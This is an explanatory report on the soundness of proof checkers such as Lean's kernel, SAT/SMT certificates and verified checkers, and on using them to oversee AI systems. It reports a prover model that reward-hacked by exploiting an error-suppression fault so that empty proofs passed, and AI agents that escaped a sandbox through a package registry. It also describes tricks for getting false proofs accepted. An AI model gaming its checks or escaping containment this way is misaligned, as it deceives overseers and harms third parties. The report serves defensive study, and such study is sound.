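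These are the recollections of well-informed users, not survey results, and they could easily miss a case. People mostly formalise theorems they already have good reason to believe. If a kernel bug let a faulty step through, the theorem would probably still be true, and nobody would have a reason to recheck the proof. The reliable way to find such a step is to recheck the whole library with a repaired kernel. Mathlib has passed that test, so it does not depend on any of the bugs fixed by late November 2026. Each Lean project outside Mathlib, and each library of another proof assistant, needs its own recheck.

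### The DeepSeek-Prover proofs

The best-documented false acceptance in AI theorem proving dates from April 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that writes Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two versions, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, both trained partly by reinforcement learning. During that training, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

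The large model solved a record 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems stated in Lean. The small model surprised the researchers by solving 13 problems that the large one could not. It often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns a cardinal number (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number. The large model never used it. Ren and colleagues presented the technique as a skill that the small model had discovered during training, and printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix. On PutnamBench, the small model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs straight away but only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved its score on every other benchmark they tried.

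Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, announced the record on Lean's chat forum. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, pointed out in the same thread that neither proof in the appendix seemed to prove anything. One was supposed to show that ab ≤ n for certain numbers a, b and n that describe a matrix. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, reprint it, and its core comes down to three lines:

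- ab = toNat(ab)
- toNat(ab) ≤ toNat(n), by `apply?`
- toNat(n) = n

The first and last lines only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The middle line has to solve the problem itself, and the proof leaves this to `apply?`, a command that searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. If no lemma closes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so the user can keep working. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

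DeepSeek tested its models with Lean 4.9.0, in which the warning could vanish. Thomas Zhu, another participant in the thread, found that this "proof" of False produced no complaint:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

It gets through as follows:

1. `Type*` refers to a type without fixing its universe level. `Cardinal.toNat` has the same effect in DeepSeek's proofs.
2. `apply?` finds nothing and inserts a hidden `sorry` of a special kind, which Lean uses to mark places where it has already reported an error. To avoid repeating itself, Lean suppresses the messages that follow. But `apply?` had reported nothing.
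3. Lean can't settle the universe level, so it gives up before sending the theorem to the kernel. It suppresses this error too.

The user sees no errors or warnings, but the theorem doesn't exist. According to Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, DeepSeek's software judged proofs by Lean's messages, so it counted a proof as successful when Lean printed none.

The kernel was not at fault, because it never received the proof. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reviews the checks DeepSeek could have used. Rebuilding the file would not have helped. Lean4checker, which sends every theorem in a compiled file through the kernel again, would not have helped either, because this theorem wasn't in the file. Checking which axioms the theorem depends on would have exposed the problem, since Lean would have reported the theorem as unknown. GasStationManager's tool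 SafeVerify also caught it, because it compares the compiled file with a list of the theorems it should contain. Comparator does the same.

### What DeepSeek withdrew

DeepSeek had published 439 solutions to problems from miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems, and several users rechecked them. One proof failed, and it was the only one containing `apply?`. Another needed nearly 18 gigabytes of memory but passed on a bigger machine. On 3 June George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported that all 49 of DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs passed SafeVerify, so the `apply?` fault had not inflated that score. Tsoukalas also read the proofs and found that mistakes in the Lean statements of two problems had made them much too easy. Correcting those statements lowered the score to 47 out of 657, which was still a record and is the figure that *Goedel-Prover-V2* later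 cites.

DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to posts in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. The bad miniF2F proof is no longer among the published solutions, and the results table shows one fewer solved problem.

The revision also says that the large model didn't use the trick. GasStationManager doubted this, because the table with the missing problem was supposed to show the large model's results. But Ren and colleagues had explained that they collected the results on that half of miniF2F throughout training, when a 7-billion-parameter model did much of the proof search, so a small model could have written that proof too.

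The model could have learned this exploit without understanding it. It only had to combine `apply?` with an open universe level once, by luck, and the reward then made the combination more likely. Zhu at first thought it was a coincidence, but later concluded that the model had found and exploited the fault, because nothing in the problems called for `Cardinal.toNat`. Rute had wondered why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, since it could have "solved" anything that way. One reason is probably that `apply?` alone still triggered the warning.

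The fault still affected people who kept using the old version after the fix. More than a year after the original episode, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) again tested the small DeepSeek model with Lean 4.9.0. In one proof, the model tried several tactics in turn and used `apply?` when they failed. The proof compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but a check of its axioms showed that it was incomplete. Other researchers had already taken precautions. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a proof-search tool that bans `apply?` by default, and *Prover Agent* (2025) reports rerunning a competing model to get a baseline free of such errors.

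GasStationManager asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to check the bad miniF2F proof without access to Lean. Both picked out the `apply?` line. But they also rejected a valid proof, the one that needed so much memory, because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics.

### How a correct kernel accepts a worthless theorem

The two PutnamBench problems with faulty statements are a different kind of failure, in which every part of Lean works properly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a clear example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. It concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose minimal period N, the smallest shift that leaves the word unchanged, is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n shorter words have a certain property.

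An early Lean version expressed "N is minimal" like this:

- No number smaller than N is a period of the word.

But in Lean, 0 counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Since 0 is smaller than N, no word can satisfy this assumption. A solver can therefore derive a contradiction in a few lines and conclude whatever the problem asks for. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because a theorem about every word that meets the conditions is true when no word meets them. The statement should have been worded "no positive number smaller than N".

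Rute learned from the revised paper that a DeepSeek model had found and used the contradiction before CombiBench's maintainers corrected the problem.

### The audit of five benchmarks

To see how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that examine Lean statements for typical mistakes. They ran them on five benchmarks in 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. These were the main types:

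| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may go below zero | 796 |
| Square roots, logarithms and similar functions outside their usual range | 540 |
| Whole-number division that may drop a remainder | 538 |
| Axioms added to the problem file | 199 |
| Counterexamples | 79 |

The first four types arise because Lean gives every operation a value, even where mathematicians would call it undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers. For example, one problem in the FormalMath benchmark states that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b = a + 2 works. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b is never below 0 and b² − 4b + 5 is always at least 5. The Lean version is therefore false,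 since 2 equals 1² + 1 but does not have the second form.

Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings. A division is harmless if something elsewhere in the problem rules out a zero divisor, and the programs can't always detect this. The total also counts many problems more than once, since it includes seven versions of miniF2F.

The 398 findings with a machine-checked certificate are more reliable, but they aren't 398 false acceptances either. Half are the axioms, all of them in ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its model. Even a true axiom is a problem, because a solver can cite it instead of proving it. One example in the audit states that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true because the expression equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. The 79 counterexamples have the opposite effect, because no one can prove a false statement with a sound kernel.

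These impossible problems make provers look worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the certified problems by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected ones. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises.

Programs like these can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem in English. The researchers tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known errors. The models caught about nine errors in ten, but at least two thirds of their alarms were false.

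Wrong statements turn up in research too. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a Lean version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of open problems, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to formalise solutions to about ten Erdős problems, considers such misstatements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

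Someone who does want to cheat can change what a statement means without changing how it looks. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefines "+" as multiplication in one line and then proves a theorem that Lean displays as "1 + 0 = 0". Lean's standard checks accept the theorem, and the kernel makes no error, because the statement it checks is that 1 times 0 is 0.

### Two faults in Lean's compiled code

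The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 exploited a mismatch between the definition of Lean's substring function and its compiled code. Given a request for a single byte at an astronomically large position, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it contained text. Fermat's theorem follows from this contradiction. Anthropic had by then announced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

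The other fault turned up in a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, in which a Claude agent was set to attack the code in April 2026. The proofs and documentation had been removed so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made nearly 106 million test runs.

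It found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The runtime stored this sum in 64 bits, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then had 23 bytes of memory but treated the array as having room for n, so it could write far beyond the end. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

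The agent also crashed lean-zip with a small file whose headers listed several exabytes of data. The library tried to reserve that much memory without checking the file's actual size. The bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but the proofs are only part of the reason, because Lean manages memory automatically and its programs rarely have such errors anyway. The overflow doesn't refute the theorem about compression, because that theorem concerns the mathematical definitions and not the machine code. No one seems to have used the overflow to prove False, though Selsam's models did so with another memory fault in the runtime a few months later.

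### Kernels, surrounding software and statements

The known cases in which people or their software accepted a Lean proof in earnest, although it didn't prove the intended claim, divide up like this:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kernel | None known |
| Surrounding software | Two PutnamBench proofs and one miniF2F proof by DeepSeek's models in 2025; one PutnamBench proof that passed the first checks in 2026 |
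| Wrong statement | Two of DeepSeek's 49 PutnamBench problems; the CombiBench problem about words; Erdős Problem 124 |

The four-to-four split means little, because these cases surfaced by accident or through rechecks of a few well-known results. Two are known only because DeepSeek printed them in an appendix, and "several" more of the small model's PutnamBench proofs belong in the middle row. Nearly all the cases come from AI provers, whose results attract scrutiny and volunteers who use spare computers to recheck them.

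Other samples give different proportions, depending on where people looked. The benchmark audit covered only problem files, so all 398 of its certified findings concern what the files state or assume. Voss's list of threads about tricking Lean includes the kernel bug and five dated cases involving other parts of the system, among them a metaprogram that hid a proof of False and an option that switches off the kernel's checks. It also links to half a dozen threads about `native_decide`. In the summer of 2026, people searched Lean's kernel and found eight soundness bugs in a month. In the three verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, most of the bugs were in unverified code, which would never come up in a study of mathematical proofs.

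Kernel bugs are also the hardest of these faults to notice. Anyone who knows the subject can spot a wrong statement by reading it, and listing a theorem's axioms reveals a hidden `sorry`. A proof that exploits a kernel bug can have the right statement and list only the standard axioms, so only a different or repaired kernel would reveal the problem. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence that Mathlib is free of such proofs, because it has been rechecked in this way, than that the thousands of AI-written proofs checked by only one version of one kernel are.

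## Certificates, independent checkers and verified checkers

Users who don't want to rely on one large program can have it produce a certificate and check that with a simpler program, run a second checker on the same proof, or use a checker that someone has proved correct. Each option reduces the amount of code they must trust, but none eliminates it.

### How a SAT solver proves "unsat"

Certificates work best for SAT solvers, which decide formulas whose variables can only be true or false. Most SMT solvers have a SAT solver inside them. Its input is a list of clauses, each stating that at least one of several things is true. No values of a and b satisfy all four of these:

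1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A certificate adds clauses to the list until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Two are enough here:

5. a (from 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, a checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, but clause 2 forces b to be false, so a must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts from line 5, which makes a true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true, but clause 4 forces b to be false. The checker made no assumption this time, so the original clauses contradict each other.

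The solver may have tried billions of combinations before it found these lines, but the checker only has to work out which values they force. DRAT, the usual format, leaves out the references in brackets, so a DRAT checker must find the relevant clauses itself. The LRAT format includes them, which makes the checker simpler. A separate program can add the references to a DRAT file, and nobody needs to trust it, because a wrong reference makes the final check fail.

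DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver can introduce a new variable x as a name for "a and b". The definition excludes no values of a and b, and it can make a proof much shorter.

Certificates can still be very large. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used a SAT solver to show that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue contains a solution of a² + b² = c² with all three numbers the same colour. The certificate was about 200 terabytes.

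### What the SAT competition gained

The annual SAT competition introduced tracks for certified "unsat" answers in 2013 and later made certificates compulsory in its main track. Without certificates, the organisers could be sure an "unsat" was wrong only if somebody found a solution to the formula. If every solver that finished wrongly answered "unsat", they all scored a point. With certificates, a solver gets credit for an "unsat" only if the checker accepts its reasoning, so the answer can be checked even when no other solver can handle the formula.

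This also solves half of the test-oracle problem that made fuzzing difficult. A tester can give a SAT solver any formula, then check the solution if the answer is "sat" or the certificate if it is "unsat". A rejected certificate doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, because the fault may be in the code that writes the certificate, but it helps developers find the fault.

The competition has typically allowed solvers 5,000 seconds per formula and the certificate checker 40,000 seconds. Certification can therefore take several times as much computing time as solving, though users can usually use the answer before it finishes.

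### How far SMT solvers have got

An SMT certificate has to justify more kinds of steps. Arithmetic steps can be short. Suppose that a solver has found these three conditions contradictory:

- x ≤ 2
- y ≤ 3
- 2x + y ≥ 8

The certificate only has to list the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. Doubling the first condition and adding the second gives 2x + y ≤ 7, which contradicts the third. Steps about strings, arrays or "for all" need other rules, and so does every simplification the solver makes before solving.

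Checking simplifications is important because many of the soundness bugs that fuzzers found were in rewriters. A correct checker would reject a step that used Z3's faulty rule for XNOR with three inputs. But if the certificate records only that the solver simplified the formula, and the checker accepts this without checking it, the bug goes undetected.

Early proof-producing solvers often had to switch off some of their best techniques or write proofs with large, hard-to-check steps. Barbosa, Reynolds and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver*, redesigned cvc5 so that each of its parts can record its own reasoning in detail. cvc5 can write proofs in Alethe, a format also used by the solver veriT, among other formats. *Carcara* (Andreotti, Lachnitt and Barbosa, 2023) describes an independent Alethe checker written in Rust. Alethe allows both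 small and large steps, and Carcara can break some of the large steps into smaller ones. Carcara also allows holes, which are steps without a justification, but reports any proof that contains them as incomplete.

An SMT solver's "unsat" answer can be certified only if the solver still finishes while keeping a record, the certificate has no holes, and the checker also finishes. The share of answers that meet these conditions varies with the kind of problem. The chances are best for plain logic with equality and linear arithmetic, where the methods are old and well understood. They are worse for newer or more complicated kinds of data, where solvers also tend to have more bugs. SMT-COMP, the annual solver competition, added a proof track in 2022, but only as an unranked exhibition.

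Isabelle routinely uses certificates. Its `smt` command gets a proof from a solver such as veriT or Z3 and replays the steps in Isabelle's kernel, so a solver bug can make the command fail but can't produce a false theorem. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus normally accept the solver's "unsat" without checking a proof. Even with a valid certificate, their users would still need assurance that the formula describes the program, such as the Isabelle proofs that accompany translations from Viper.

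### Two checkers with a fault in common

Lean's proofs are already detailed enough for a second program to recheck. In March 2026 Leo de Moura argued that several kernels protect Lean's users because an attacker must defeat every kernel at once. The kernels give less protection if they share bugs.

If each checker wrongly accepts a false proof with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, two checkers both accept it with probability p² and three all accept it with probability p³. When p is one in 1,000, these probabilities are one in a million and one in a billion.

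Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's errors come from a fault that both share. This fault lets through one false proof in 10,000. The remaining errors coincide on fewer than one false proof in a million, so both checkers fail on about one false proof in 9,900, roughly a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. A third checker with the same fault would barely help, since one false proof in 10,000 would still pass all three.

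These probabilities apply to honest mistakes. An attacker chooses the proof and needs only one invalid proof that every checker accepts. Finding a separate bug in each checker isn't enough by itself, because a step that exploits the first checker's bug will normally fail in the second. The attacker needs a single expression that exploits both bugs. Kumar showed that this is possible with a malformed expression that Lean and an old version of nanoda both accepted because of unrelated bugs.

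### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its results with a reference program's.

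Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, given how often each program failed, that would have happened on only about 130. On a couple of inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had not copied each other, but they had trouble with some of the same awkward cases.

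A second program still helped a lot. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while both programs in a random pair failed on about 13. If the failures had been independent, that second number would have been less than one. So the experiment supports using two checkers, but not calculating their combined error rate by squaring the error rate of one.

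Proof kernels are larger than Knight and Leveson's programs and have more experienced authors, and attackers may choose their inputs. Kernel authors also lack a specification separate from any of the programs, which Knight and Leveson's programmers had. In January 2026, discussing the Lean Kernel Arena, Breitner said that checker authors had "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". In February Breitner was still unsure whether they should copy all of its odd behaviour. An author who settles doubtful cases by looking at the official kernel may copy its mistakes.

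### What Lean's checkers get wrong together

Lean Kernel Arena has enough checkers to look for shared errors directly. In late November 2026, its 36 entries included programs written in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and TeX. In its published results, 14 of the 97 invalid proofs were accepted by at least one checker, and seven were accepted by two or more.

The 36 entries are not 36 independent checkers, since some are variants or ports of others. For instance, metalean-slow and metalean-fast made nearly the same mistakes, and nanoclo has a Fortran counterpart. This table shows the seven shared errors, counting each of those two pairs as one family in the last column:

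| Invalid proof | Checkers that accepted it | Families that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` | 6 | 4 |
| `nested-name-capture` | 3 | 2 |
| `nested-rec-hijack` | 3 | 2 |
| `nested-rec-rule-nfields` | 3 | 2 |
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel` | 3 | 2 |
| `const-level-arity` | 2 | 2 |
| `inductive-undeclared-universe` | 2 | 2 |

All seven errors involve at least two families. Four of them concern nested types, the feature behind Kumar's bug. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, checkers tend to have errors in the same difficult places.

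Chance alone would produce some overlap. Of the 97 invalid proofs, 47 are short tutorial exercises, and only one checker wrongly accepted any of these, once. If the families' other mistakes had fallen at random among the remaining 50 proofs, about three proofs would have been accepted by two or more families, compared with the actual seven. The numbers are small, and the families may be more closely related than their names suggest, so this is only weak evidence of how often independent authors make the same mistake.

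The three leading checkers do much better, each rejecting all 97 invalid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel also accepted all 150 valid ones. But these scores don't measure how likely the checkers are to accept a new false proof, because people wrote many of the tests after finding the bugs, which the developers then fixed. Writing the tests has still helped developers, and by late February 2026 it had exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean.

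A second checker can help because a trick that depends closely on one program's internal details is unlikely to work on another. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a proof of False that the official kernel accepted in several versions, including 4.33.0. The proof relied on the kernel's hashes, which are short numbers it computes from expressions to compare them quickly. The kernel checked its store of known equalities only when two expressions had the same hash. The proof's author chose names and padding so that the hashes matched in one place but not in another. As a result, the kernel first treated a type as a proposition and later let the proof read data out of it. Other kernels rejected the proof at one of these two points.

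A mistake about what the rules require is more likely to recur in other checkers. For example, the official kernel and nanoda both got the stuck test for propositions wrong, though lean4lean probably did not. Kumar's bug affected the official kernel and lean4lean but not nanoda. Both cases give some support to de Moura's argument, since one of the three leading checkers did not have the fault.

Lean4lean has a separate code base, but it adds less protection than an independent checker would. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is not really independent, because it was derived directly from the C++ kernel and so probably has some of the same bugs. Nanoda is therefore the better choice for a user who can run only one extra checker, at least on grounds of independence.

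Requiring several checkers to agree can also exclude valid proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file about fluid dynamics, and nanoda declined two others. Requiring all three leading checkers to accept a proof would therefore have excluded nine valid ones. This is a completeness problem, not a soundness bug, but people who often see false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

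### Proving a checker correct

Someone can also prove that a checker follows its rules on every input. This covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the proof covers the whole checker and the assumptions hold. The projects below differ greatly in how much they have proved:

| Checker | What its authors have proved | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| cake_lpr, for SAT certificates | If it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the formula in the file has no solution | HOL4, the mathematical model of the processor, the hardware and the operating system |
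| Candle, a version of HOL Light | Every theorem it produces follows from the rules of higher-order logic | The same, and the consistency of the logic |
| MetaRocq's checker | It accepts an expression exactly when the project's definition of Rocq's rules allows it | That definition, the termination check and the assumption that Rocq's computations end |
| lean4lean | Its main type-checking functions follow Lean's rules, given a fixed set of earlier definitions | The unfinished parts, some unproved conjectures, and Lean's compiler and runtime |

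The proofs for *cake_lpr* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2021) and *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) come closest to covering the program that actually runs. Both projects used CakeML, a language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source code. A compiler bug like those in Dafny would therefore contradict a theorem. The researchers carried out their proofs in HOL4, a proof assistant related to HOL Light.

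For SAT solvers, this means users have to trust very few things. The solver and the program that converts its certificate to LRAT can both be large and buggy. If cake_lpr accepts the LRAT certificate, a bug in either program can't have produced a wrong "unsat". Users still must check that the formula expresses the right question.

MetaRocq is a project to define Rocq's rules in Rocq and verify a type checker for them. Unusually, it includes a proof that the checker accepts exactly what those rules allow. Nobody could prove the same about Lean's type checker, which is known to be incomplete. But Carneiro points out that MetaRocq can't check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks template polymorphism and a rule about functions. It also assumes that the termination check is correct. Three of the Rocq bugs that received vulnerability numbers in August 2026 were in that check, so MetaRocq's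 theorem does not currently cover them.

### How much of lean4lean is verified

Carneiro took the opposite approach with lean4lean, first making it work on real Lean libraries and leaving the work of proving the checker correct for later. It can check all of Mathlib, which took about 59 minutes in Carneiro's benchmark, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

The verification starts from a short list of typing rules and relates the program to them. Four functions do most of the work, and Carneiro has proved the following about them:

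- If the function that compares two well-formed expressions answers "equal", the rules make them equal.
- If either of the two functions that simplify an expression returns a result, the result is equal to the original.
- If the function that works out types returns a type, the expression really has that type.

Lean's rules permit some computations that never end, so lean4lean limits how deeply these functions can call each other and reports an error after 1,000 levels. The proofs apply only when the functions return an answer.

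Carneiro lists several unfinished parts, including everything about inductive types and projections, as well as the function that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. So the theorems show that the core works given a fixed collection of earlier definitions, but not yet that the complete checker builds that collection correctly.

At least five of the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July and August 2026 were in these areas of the official kernel. Two concerned nested inductive types, and the other three concerned an induction rule, a projection and the acceptance of opaque declarations. Lean4lean itself contained Kumar's bug. This doesn't contradict Carneiro's theorems, which are about the core, but it shows why users of a partly verified checker need to know which parts are verified.

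Because lean4lean closely resembles the C++ kernel, it is a poor independent checker, but the resemblance is an advantage for verification. Both programs do the same things in the same order, so a proof about one gives indirect evidence about the other. When a proof fails, the cause is often a fault in both.

### Bugs that failed proofs revealed

Carneiro found the 2025 kernel bug this way. Every Lean expression carries a 64-bit number that stores facts about it, such as how far the checker has to look for variables in it. The checker uses these facts to skip unnecessary work. Carneiro needed to prove that the stored facts were always right, but could not because the numbers can overflow.

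Lean did test for overflow, but its `panic!` function printed an error message and then let the program continue with the value 0. For these facts, 0 was the worst possible value, because it meant "there are no variables here". Carneiro turned this into a contradiction about universe levels:

1. Start with a variable level u and replace it with "the larger of 0 and u". This is always equal to u.
2. Repeat this 2²⁴ times, about 16.8 million. The result still equals u, but the nesting is deep enough to cause an overflow.
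3. Lean now thinks that the result contains no variable, so it treats the same construction with another variable v as equal.
4. So u and v are equal, whatever levels they stand for. In particular, level 0 equals level 1.

This brings back the paradoxes that universe levels are meant to prevent. Random testing would be very unlikely to produce 16.8 million nested operations, but the missing proof led directly to this case.

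Lean's developers made the program crash when the overflow occurs, so nobody can exploit it any more. Carneiro is not fully satisfied with the repair. The definition that Lean still exposes implies that the stored number never exceeds a certain limit, but the true value for a conceivable expression could exceed it. Lean4lean's verification therefore still uses an assumption about this function that Carneiro calls unsound. No running program can reach the cases where the assumption is false, but this cannot be proved in Lean's logic.

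MetaRocq's developers also found a bug in Rocq. According to Carneiro, it came up in their work on strengthening, the principle that removing an unused variable from an expression's context doesn't change what the expression equals. This principle is difficult to prove, even though it sounds obvious.

Verification has also exposed errors in earlier paper proofs. In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro claimed to prove that if an expression has two types in Lean, those types are equal under Lean's rules. While formalising the argument, Carneiro found a mistake in one of the technical lemmas, and the result is now a conjecture. Carneiro still believes it and says that the thesis's argument for Lean's consistency can be made without it. But lean4lean's correctness proof needs some version of the result, which is therefore one of the "unproved conjectures" in the table.

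### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This might seem to rule out a verified Lean checker written in Lean, or a verified Rocq checker written in Rocq. It does not, because the claim that such a checker never accepts a proof of False has two parts:

- The checker accepts a theorem only if the rules allow someone to derive it.
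- The rules don't allow anyone to derive False.

The first part is an ordinary statement about a program, like the statement that a compiler translates correctly, and it could be true even if the logic were inconsistent. All the bugs in the official Lean kernel described above were failures of this part. The second part is the consistency of the logic, which a consistent system cannot prove about itself because of Gödel's theorem.

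MetaRocq's developers have to assume that every computation ends, because a proof of this in Rocq's logic would lead to a proof of that logic's consistency. Lean4lean avoids the problem by giving up at a fixed recursion depth.

Proving the second part requires a stronger system. *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) gives two such proofs. The first adds an axiom to HOL Light that provides larger sets, then proves the consistency of HOL Light's ordinary logic. The second uses unmodified HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version without the axiom that infinite sets exist. For Lean, the existing argument relies on inaccessible cardinals, and Carneiro noted in 2025 that nobody had yet formalised it.

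Verifying a checker in its own system has another weakness, unrelated to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A bug in Lean's kernel might let it accept a faulty proof that lean4lean is correct. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, and anyone worried about it can recheck the proof with nanoda. The proofs about Candle and cake_lpr similarly depend on HOL4, which checked both and whose own kernel is conventional software.

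## What the record implies for overseeing AI systems with formal checkers

Some AI safety researchers want proof checkers to help decide which outputs of a powerful AI system people can safely use. A kernel bug matters more in this setting than in mathematics, because the proof's author may have a strong incentive to get an invalid proof accepted.

### The argument for stopping at a checker

The argument begins with a shortage of reviewers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. A second AI system could review the first one's work. But it might have the same blind spots, or bad aims of its own, so something would have to oversee it too. A proof checker seems to offer a place to stop:

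1. Capable AI systems produce more than people can check, and some of it is too hard for people to judge.
2. People can demand a formal proof that an output has the properties they want.
3. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can judge proofs that it could never have produced.
4. The program has no aims, so it has no motive to pass bad work and nobody can talk it into doing so.
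5. People can understand the program well enough to trust it, so nothing further has to oversee it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a proof, like a needle in a haystack, is hard to find but easy to check. It says that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, and that people "need not understand the system or proof", only that code. It cites Norman Megill, the creator of Metamath, but even Metamath's very simple checkers have reportedly had soundness bugs.

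The argument is right that checking is easier than proving, and that a checker has no motives to corrupt. But a checker can still be wrong, and an AI system with its own aims can search for its errors. The argument also assumes that people can state what they want as a formal property.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it. In one of their examples, a machine makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the machine would make a sequence only with a proof that the risk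 of harm stays below a fixed limit.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing is inadequate for dangerous systems. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by the guarantees they give, with ad hoc tests at level 1, fuzzing at levels 4 and 5, and formal proofs at levels 9 and 10. Most of the evidence that Lean's kernel is sound, such as test suites and audits, falls in the lower half of this scale.

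In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library used by about a million developers, argues that proposals to oversee AI systems with formal verification claim too much. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound, and that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

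Dalrymple and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that the verifier can judge each output without looking inside the network that produced it. They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but explicit assumptions can still weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. By their formula, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps then has at least a 90% chance of being safe. For 10,000 steps, the guarantee drops to 37%.

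*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives an example of a world model that would have failed. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, with its production safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through the registry that supplied the environment's software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry only delivered packages, but the registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

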